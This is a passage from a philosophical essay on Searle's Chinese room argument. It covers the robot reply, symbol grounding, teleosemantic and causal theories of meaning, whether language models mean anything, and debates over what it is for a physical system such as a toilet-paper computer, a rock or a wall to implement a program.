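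Searle pointed out that anyone who makes the robot reply tacitly concedes that there is more to thinking than manipulating formal symbols, because the reply adds causal relations with the outside world. He also imagined himself inside the robot, following his rules. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this or what the robot is looking at. He concludes that neither he nor the robot has the relevant thoughts.

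His second answer has the same weakness as his reply to those who said that the whole system understands Chinese, since the robot might understand Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. Fodor, who defended the robot reply in a commentary published with Searle's article, added that the causal links have to be of the right kind. He thought Searle had shown only that a chain running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind, which is unsurprising. But Fodor didn't say what the right kind was, and a supporter of strong AI can't easily reject a chain because a person carries out the steps, since on that view anyone can run the program.

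The concession is harder to assess, because Searle wasn't consistent about what strong AI includes. At one point he describes it as the view that running a formal program "with the right input and output" is sufficient for intentionality. If the input is the actual rain, strong AI already includes a connection with the world, and the robot reply involves no concession. If the input is only a row of symbols, accepting the reply means giving up the sufficiency thesis, because the same program could run on a roll with no cameras. The second interpretation fits the rest of his article better. He repeatedly says his target is a claim about programs, and a program can't specify what is on the other side of a camera.

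### Causes, histories and purposes

In 1980 Searle asked what he has when he understands English that he lacks with Chinese, and why we couldn't give it to a machine. His answer was the brain's causal powers, which he left unspecified and others have tried to describe.

Harnad named the difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one string of meaningless characters to another forever. Harnad argued that at least some symbols need a connection with things that doesn't depend on an interpreter, and he proposed that the abilities to detect, sort and act on those things could supply it. A robot would need real sensors, because a simulated camera only gives the program more symbols. A program therefore can't provide grounding, as Harnad understands it, on any hardware. He left open whether a grounded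 robot would mean anything by its symbols.

A connection isn't enough by itself, because it leaves no room for mistakes. If a spray of water from a garden hose also makes the rain camera drop a stone, then the stone goes with rain or hoses. We would like to say that the machine is mistaken about the hose, but if the stone means whatever causes it, it means "rain or a hose" and is never wrong. Three philosophers became well known for their attempts to solve this problem:

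- Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In an animal that learns, a brain state can get this function when it comes to control a movement because it indicated, say, food. It keeps the function when it later occurs without any food.
- Ruth Millikan looked to the history of selection. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. Most slaps may be false alarms, but they mean danger, because slapping survived among beavers thanks to the occasions when there was danger.
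- Fodor relied on a dependence between causes. Hoses drop a stone only because rain does, and if rain stopped doing so, hoses would stop too. But rain would still drop stones if hoses didn't. So the stone means rain.

On Dretske's theory, the stones in the skylight roll have only derived meaning, because an engineer gave them the function of indicating rain. They would have a better claim to meaning of their own if the machine changed its own rules according to what happened when it closed the skylight. Millikan's theory has a more important consequence here. If a gale happened to blow toilet paper and stones into an exact copy of the skylight roll, including its cameras, the copy would run the same program, but its stones would mean nothing because they would have no history. Fodor's theory doesn't require a history, but it does require something outside the program to cause the symbols.

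Whichever of these theories is right, two machines can run the same program while only one of them has symbols that mean anything, as axiom 3 implies. The theories therefore support Searle's claim that the program alone isn't enough, but not his further claim that a robot with the right causes and history would still have no thoughts. He based that further claim on what he would notice if he were inside the robot, and the axioms don't imply it.

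One argument for axiom 3 doesn't use the Chinese room. In 1975 Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call it "water". He argued that when one of them uses the word, she refers to the local liquid, even if everything in her head matches what is in the head of someone on Earth. If he is right, internal organization alone doesn't fix what a word refers to, so a program on a roll of toilet paper, which is only internal organization, can't fix it either.

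Searle couldn't make much use of this argument, because it applies to brains as well. If what a woman's word refers to depends on what is in her rivers, then her brain alone doesn't determine it, but Searle believed that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. In his 1983 book *Intentionality*, he argued against Putnam that meanings are in the head.

### Whether language models mean anything

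The same arguments have returned with language models. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages well enough to keep up small talk. But when an islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that reference isn't the whole of meaning. They argued that much of what people know about a word is how it relates to other words, and that language models capture a good deal of this.

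Piantadosi and Hill's view conflicts with axiom 3 to the extent that they count these relations among symbols as a kind of meaning. A defender of language models could avoid the conflict by pointing out that people who have seen rain wrote most of the text the models learn from. A chain of causes runs from actual rain, through those writers, to the numbers in the model. Similarly, someone who has never seen a platypus can think about one after reading about it, though Searle would say that this reader already had many other thoughts to build on. In any case, the chain belongs to the model's history. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same numbers, the result would be the same program without that history. So axiom 3 could be true and existing language models could still mean something by what they print.

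*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives the AND/OR case in the related debate about consciousness. It argues that one physical gate computes different functions for different observers, so computational structure can't be what makes anything conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) answers this kind of argument by separating labels from organization. An observer may label a list of numbers inside a neural network "cat", but whether the network runs a given computation depends on how its parts affect one another, not on the observer.

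This is a reasonable distinction, and it weakens the argument from the gate to consciousness, because the gate's wiring is the same whatever anyone calls its voltages. But it doesn't make the list of numbers refer to cats. The woman's rule has a definite organization too, but that doesn't determine whether she is computing AND or OR. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* doesn't settle whether a system's surroundings or purposes also help determine what it computes. If they do, researchers won't be able to find out what a language model's numbers mean just by inspecting them. They will also have to look at where the numbers came from and what people use them for.

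## What it takes for stones to run a program

In 1980 Searle assumed that a roll of toilet paper could run the same program as Schank's computer. Ten years later he decided that he should have asked what it means for something to run a program. His answer is a problem for strong AI, but also for his own toilet paper example.

### A rule that never comes into play

A program is abstract, so anyone who claims that a roll of toilet paper is running one has to say which physical states match which states of the program. In the doubling program, a formal state consists of a pattern of Xs and Os, a position on the tape and a rule number. The matching physical state consists of a pattern of stones and bare sheets, plus the positions of the woman's two fingers, one on the roll and one on her table of rules. Philosophers call this matching a mapping.

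The states also have to follow one another in the right way. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, says roughly that a physical system realizes a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's formal states so that, for every rule, if the system were in a state matching the rule's first state and received the matching input, it would go into a state matching the rule's next state. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, combines the rules into one function, δ, and requires that, for every state *s* and input *i*, a system in *s* that received *i* would go into the state δ(*s*, *i*).

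The word "would" matters because a program usually has rules that a given run doesn't use. When the woman doubles two stones, she never needs the entry for a stone under rule 8, which tells her to move left and stay on rule 8. She needs it only if she starts with three or more stones. If someone tore that entry out of her table, she would still double two stones in the same 25 moves. But by this definition she would no longer be running the doubling program, because she would get stuck if she started with three stones.

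Under a weaker definition, the system only has to go to the right next state whenever it is actually in a matching state. The torn table meets this definition because the missing case never comes up. Most of the dispute about whether rocks and walls run programs depends on which of these definitions is right.

### The woman's share of the work

Loose stones on a roll fail the stronger test. If the woman goes to lunch after twelve moves, rule 1 requires someone to pick up a stone, but the stone stays where it is. As in the systems reply, the whole machine includes the table and whoever or whatever moves the stones. "A computer made of toilet paper and stones" is therefore slightly misleading. It can make people picture only stones lying on paper, which nobody should expect to think even if strong AI is true.

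Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, thinks the stronger test is too strict. When he works through a Turing machine's steps on paper, he draws each sketch of the tape because he understands the instructions and chooses to follow them, so one sketch doesn't cause the next. He also imagines Searle in the Chinese room flipping a coin before every step and following the rule only if it comes up heads. If every flip comes up heads and Searle hands out the right answer, Schweizer says that Searle has carried out the program, although nobody could have relied on him to do so. On this view, the correct steps only have to occur in the correct order.

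Schweizer distinguishes performing a computation, which is a single series of events, from fully instantiating a program, which no physical device ever does. For example, a pocket calculator with a six-digit limit can't add a million and a million. He asks how many cases a device must be able to handle, beyond those it is actually given, to count as running the program, and he sees no principled place to draw the line.

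His distinction is useful, but strong AI needs more than a performance. Someone who understands the story about the burned hamburger could also have answered questions that nobody asked. If the coin had come up tails, the system would have had no answer to the next question, so one lucky run is poor evidence of understanding. The missing line is less of a problem than Schweizer suggests, because people can't follow endless sentences either, and a supporter of strong AI can specify a program with a finite memory and require the machine to handle every case within it.

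The woman can meet the stronger test without being a mechanical device, because Rescorla asks that a system conform to its rules reliably, and a careful person does. The test doesn't depend on knowing what in her brain makes her careful, so a mechanical arm that follows the table just as reliably can take her place.

### Two IBMs

Even if the roll runs a program, it may or may not be the same program that Schank's computer runs. Miłkowski argues in *Computation and Multiple Realizability* that the answer depends on how finely one describes what a computer does. The IBM 709, which used vacuum tubes, and the IBM 7090, which used transistors, had the same logical diagram and could run the same programs. But the 7090 was six times faster, was half the size, and used 70% less power.

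This looks like a perfect example of one program on two kinds of hardware. Miłkowski denies that it is, and goes through five ways of saying what a computer's function is:

| What counts as the computer's function | Do the two IBMs share it? |
|---|---|
| The causal structure in a formal model of the machine | Yes |
| Which outputs it gives for which inputs | Yes |
| The sequence of smaller steps from input to output | Yes |
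| Its connections to printers, card readers and other devices | Yes |
| Its physical performance, including speed and patterns of breakdown | No |

If physical performance is part of the function, the two machines have different functions, so they can't be two realizations of the same function. On the other four descriptions they share a function, but Miłkowski thinks they then also have the same kind of hardware. Two corkscrews can be of the same kind even if one has four threads and the other five. Someone who ignores a sixfold difference in speed when describing the function has no good reason to treat tubes and transistors as different kinds of hardware.

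He does accept one example as genuine, in which an Intel computer runs software that makes it behave like a PowerPC, a computer with a different design. The Intel machine's formal model then contains the PowerPC's model.

The toilet paper is more like this example than like the second IBM, because the woman would run Schank's program through the universal table. A supporter of strong AI might object that the complete pattern of causes on the roll therefore differs from the one in Schank's computer. But this objection would make the mind depend on which processor ran the program, and according to strong AI the program is enough.

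Miłkowski also remarks, crediting Shagrir, that nobody can really make a complex computer out of toilet paper. He grants that the same computation is logically possible in different materials, which is all Searle needs. Miłkowski emphasizes that a computation stays the same through any change of material that preserves the relevant pattern of interaction among the parts. He calls this organizational invariance, a term he takes from Chalmers. Searle could restate his example in these terms without weakening it.

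### Speed, and an elevator that stays put

The most obvious difference between the roll and an electronic computer is speed. Timing can be evidence about a program without being part of it. Miłkowski notes that cognitive psychologists use people's reaction times to work out which algorithm someone is following. A method that takes twice as many steps as another will usually take longer on the same hardware, which helps a psychologist tell them apart. The woman's roll would preserve the order of the steps but not the time between them. Schank's program specifies an order and sets no deadline, so she can run it.

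Input and output are harder to ignore. In a story by Rescorla, an architect orders an elevator and gives the engineer a table of rules for it. The table has four buttons and four states, one for each combination of door position (open or closed) and floor (first or second). The engineer builds a box that can't move. It has a door, the right buttons and a red light that goes on or off whenever the table says the elevator should change floors. When the architect complains, the engineer replies that his machine has the same pattern of causes as her model, and she fires him.

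Rescorla agrees with her. The rule is to go to the second floor, and a machine that turns off a light hasn't done that. He mentions a robot car, Junior, whose program includes a state of waiting at an intersection until it is safe to cross, so a machine can't run that program unless it can wait at intersections.

Not every program is like this. Rescorla agrees that some states are nothing more than their place in a pattern, and Schank's program doesn't require its machine to be anywhere in particular. But the woman could hardly run Junior's program. If a camera dropped stones on the roll to show an approaching truck, the truck would have passed long before she worked out whether to stop.

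Whether the toilet paper computer can run the program depends on which program a supporter of strong AI proposes. The person moving the stones can run one that takes in and gives out symbols, but not one that has to steer a body through traffic, so Searle's example doesn't apply to the latter. But a program that requires a body and a deadline is no longer purely formal, and Searle was arguing against the claim that a formal program is enough to produce intentionality.

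### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle returned to the subject in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Supporters of the computer model had enjoyed listing strange hardware that could run a program. He quoted Pylyshyn on pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine and mentioned Ned Block's logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought these examples should have worried them. Carburetors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. A carburetor has to produce a certain physical effect, whereas a computer only has to have states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s.

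Searle drew two conclusions. The first is that anything counts as a computer, since people can describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s. By this reasoning, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same form as the program. If the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs. The second, which he considered worse, is that nothing is a computer in itself. Syntax depends on an observer who treats physical states as symbols, so it is not a physical feature like mass.

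Searle stressed that this was a new argument. The Chinese room was supposed to show that a program doesn't determine what its symbols mean. The new argument was that physics doesn't determine which program is running, and Searle wrote that he "should have seen it ten years ago".

Shagrir reports that Searle repeated the claim about the wall in 1992. He says the claim threatens strong AI because, if a rock has the same functional organization as a human being, and that organization is enough for a mind, then the rock has a mind too. Shagrir mentions Searle's wall alongside an argument by Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism. Putnam showed how to find the right pattern, while Searle only asserted that the wall contains it.

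### Four states of a rock

Putnam's argument in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. For example, an automaton with two states, A and B, might have rules to go from A to B and from B to A. It would then run A, B, A, B indefinitely.

Now take a rock and look at it once a minute. Call its complete physical state *p*₁ at noon, *p*₂ a minute later, and so on. These states are all different, because light and gravity from the changing world around the rock keep affecting it. Define A as "*p*₁ or *p*₃" and B as "*p*₂ or *p*₄". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires. A different definition turns the same four minutes into something else:

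| Time | State of the rock | If A is "*p*₁ or *p*₃" | If A is "*p*₁ or *p*₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | *p*₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | *p*₂ | B | A |
| 12:02 | *p*₃ | A | B |
| 12:03 | *p*₄ | B | B |

In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) apply the same method to eight states, and get 10101010 from one grouping and 11110000 from another. The method works for any automaton without input and for any number of minutes. Putnam concluded that every ordinary object realizes every such automaton.

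Chalmers objects that the rock passes only the weaker test. He doesn't rely on the reply that "*p*₁ or *p*₃" isn't a real state of the rock, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support this reply.

### Clocks, dials and separate parts

The rock went from A to B at 12:01, but if a truck had driven by, it might have gone into a state that is neither. The grouping was made to fit one stretch of history and doesn't show what the rock would do in any other. It also leaves out rules that weren't used. If the automaton has further states, C and D, with a rule for going from C to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched a trace, the list of states an automaton goes through on one run, and Chalmers says this is much less than matching the automaton.

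Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. It also contains a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, perhaps a scratch on the surface. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B, and with the dial at 2, they stand for C, D and whatever follows. Now, if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to D. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore realizes every automaton that takes no input, even on the stronger test.

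He isn't worried by this, because an automaton without input can go through only one sequence of states, which is the wrong kind of thing to describe a mind. A videotape of his life would go through the right sequence, but it couldn't have gone differently if someone had asked him another question. An automaton with input can go through different sequences depending on the input, and a clock and a dial are no longer enough to run it.

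Even then, a simple machine can count as realizing a more complex one. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial, one can group its states so that it realizes the second. More generally, anything with the right behavior, an input record and a dial would realize every automaton that behaves in that way. Putnam had argued for a similar result, which he thought reduced functionalism to behaviorism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of how one is disposed to behave.

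Chalmers closes the loophole by giving the states an internal structure. A state of his "combinatorial" automaton is a list, like the contents of the squares on a tape. Each item must match a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another as the rules require.

The toilet paper computer shows how much harder it is to match a program than a single run of it. Seven sheets, each with or without a stone, have 128 possible patterns. The woman could be on any of the seven sheets and any of the eight rules, which makes 7,168 configurations. Doubling two stones takes her through only 26 of them. Any rock can match that run, because it needs only 26 states in a row. To match the program, the rock also needs a separate part for each sheet and the right next step from each of the other 7,142 configurations, except where that step would go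 off the end of the paper. A program like WordStar has vastly more configurations, and its next step often depends on which key someone presses. Nobody has given any reason to think that a wall meets those conditions.

Searle thought it was probably possible to rule out the wall by tightening the definition of computation, and he mentioned unpublished work that required causal relations among a program's states. The tighter definition also answers his earlier complaint about stomachs. A stomach's parts affect one another, but that isn't enough for it to count as answering questions about hamburgers under a mapping that meets the tighter definition.

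### A friend behind a locked door

Tim Maudlin drew out an awkward consequence of the stronger test in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). He described a machine built from troughs of water that goes through one particular run of a program, with extra machinery that would operate only if something turned out differently. On that run, the extra machinery does nothing.

We can construct a similar case with the roll. Instead of the table, the woman gets a list of 25 moves, such as "pick up the stone" and "move right". She follows it without looking at the stones, and doubles two stones exactly as before. She isn't running the doubling program, because she would make the same moves if there were three stones. Now suppose a friend who has the full table is asleep in the next room. If a sheet ever differs from what the list assumes, an alarm will wake him and he will take over. With his help,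 the system would do the right thing in every case, so it runs the program. If someone then locks his door, he can't take over, so the system no longer runs the program.

The stones move the same way whether the door is open or locked, and the friend sleeps throughout. But when the door locks, the system stops running the program. Suppose running that program is enough for consciousness. Locking the door on the sleeping friend would then end the consciousness, although nothing happening on the roll had changed. Maudlin found this implausible and concluded that consciousness doesn't depend on computation.

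Chalmers says in a footnote that conditionals about what would happen are part of what makes something a computation. He adds that Maudlin's argument needs an in-depth treatment, but doesn't give one there. A supporter of strong AI could insist that the locked door does make a difference, but it is hard to explain why an idle part should affect what someone is feeling now. The supporter could instead drop the conditionals and say that only the trace of the program's execution matters. But Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited time any open system (one its surroundings can affect) realizes the trace of an automaton executing a program, so rocks would again count as running programs.

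The argument is weaker when applied to intentionality. Whether a student understands long division seems to depend on what she would do with other numbers. If she has copied the answer to one problem, her teacher will want to see her try another. A machine that could give only one answer might fail to understand for the same reason, even if that answer is right. So a supporter of strong AI can reasonably say that unused rules matter to understanding, though it is still hard to see how they could matter to pain.

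### Whether a program needs an observer

Searle also concluded that running a program depends on an observer, and tightening the definition doesn't answer this. He accepted that scientists might find a pattern in his brain with the same form as vi, a text editor, but he compared this with finding a rock shaped like a chair. The rock has that shape whether or not anyone notices, but it functions as a chair only if someone uses it or regards it as one. He argued that a pattern of events, likewise, is a computation only if someone interprets it as one.

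Whether someone has a mind doesn't depend on how other people regard them. If Searle is right that whether something runs a program does depend on how people regard it, then having a mind can't consist in running a program. This argument against strong AI doesn't require the example of the stones.

Rescorla agrees that a program applies to physical objects only because people use it to describe them, but he doesn't think this makes it subjective whether the objects run the program. The words "add salt" are an instruction only because English speakers use them that way, yet whether a cook has added salt is still a matter of fact. Similarly, once people decide what the entry for rule 8 means, whether the woman would move left is not up to them.

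This seems a fair reply. The facts about what the woman or the mechanical arm would do hold whether or not anyone is watching, and a supporter of strong AI can say that those facts are what matter. Searle would answer that they don't amount to computation without an interpreter. The supporter could then stop calling the process computation and still claim that the pattern of causes is enough for a mind. Searle rejects that claim too, but his argument that computation is observer-relative doesn't refute it.

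Oddly, Searle's later view also rules out a toilet-paper computer that runs a program in its own right and contains no mind. He says in the address that a person who consciously follows rules really is running a program, and that the rules explain what she does. On his view, an electronic computer only behaves as if it were following rules, and runs a program only relative to its users. So the woman runs the doubling program whether or not anyone is watching, but the mechanical arm, the version with no person inside, runs it only if someone regards it that way. Searle can still use the arm against people who think that ordinary computers could have minds, since ordinary computers run programs in the same sense as the arm does.

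### Too many programs or too few

Searle's toilet paper and wall examples rely on different facts about programs. Many physical systems can run the same program, which Schweizer calls downward multiple realizability and illustrates with beer cans on a roll of toilet paper. Searle relies on this in his 1980 argument, where water pipes and stones run the Chinese story program. Schweizer calls it upward multiple realizability when one physical system runs many programs, as in Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar and every other program.

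The toilet paper example doesn't fit well with the argument that everything runs every program. If that argument is right, a bare roll of toilet paper already runs the Chinese story program, and nobody needs to put stones on it. The machine that Searle took from Weizenbaum would then be no better a counterexample to strong AI than any other object. Strong AI would still face an objection, because it would imply that every object has a mind. But that objection would depend on a loose definition of running a program, and a supporter could avoid it by adopting a stricter one.

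Schweizer relies only on the claim that every physical system runs more than one program, which he thinks is enough to show that there is no fact about which one it is "really" running. For example, suppose that a sheet can hold up to two stones, and that a mechanical arm puts stones on a third sheet depending on what the first two hold. If both hold two stones, it puts down two. If both are bare, it puts down none. Otherwise, it puts down one. If someone counts only a pair of stones as "yes", the third sheet is "yes" only when both of the others are. If someone else counts any stone as "yes", it is "yes" when at least one of the others is. When the first sheet holds two stones and the second is bare, the arm puts down one stone, which the first person reads as "no" and the second as "yes".

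Both descriptions pass the stronger test, so both may be true, just as a man can be both a father and a dentist. The difficulty for strong AI is that if a brain also runs several programs at once, and more than one of them is enough for a mind, then that brain will have several minds. Hemmo and Shenker call this the many-minds problem and point out that each of us seems to have only one mind. They think the only physical solution is to identify kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state, the theory Putnam attacked in 1967. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the sufficiency thesis. But a small gate with two descriptions doesn't show that any brain runs two programs that are each enough for a mind. Even if one does, someone who believes that the Chinese room contains a second mind may not see a problem.

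Schweizer advises giving up the sufficiency thesis. He says that geologists have no theory of a single condition that makes something a rock, and he sees no reason why computation alone should turn matter into a mind. He thinks psychologists can still use programs to explain how brains work, as long as the programs fit neuroscientists' findings and predict people's behavior. They can concede that a bucket of water could also count as running such a program, since this doesn't matter to their explanations.

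Supporters of strong AI can't give that answer, so they need a definition strict enough to exclude the bucket and the wall. Chalmers's definition probably does that, but it still includes the woman with her table and her roll. Each sheet is a separate part that can vary independently of the others, and she would take the right step from any pattern of stones. A stricter definition could require the parts to act on one another directly, as neurons do. This would exclude the toilet paper, because one sheet affects another only through her hands. But it would also exclude Schank's computer, because the numbers in an ordinary computer's memory affect one another only through a processor.
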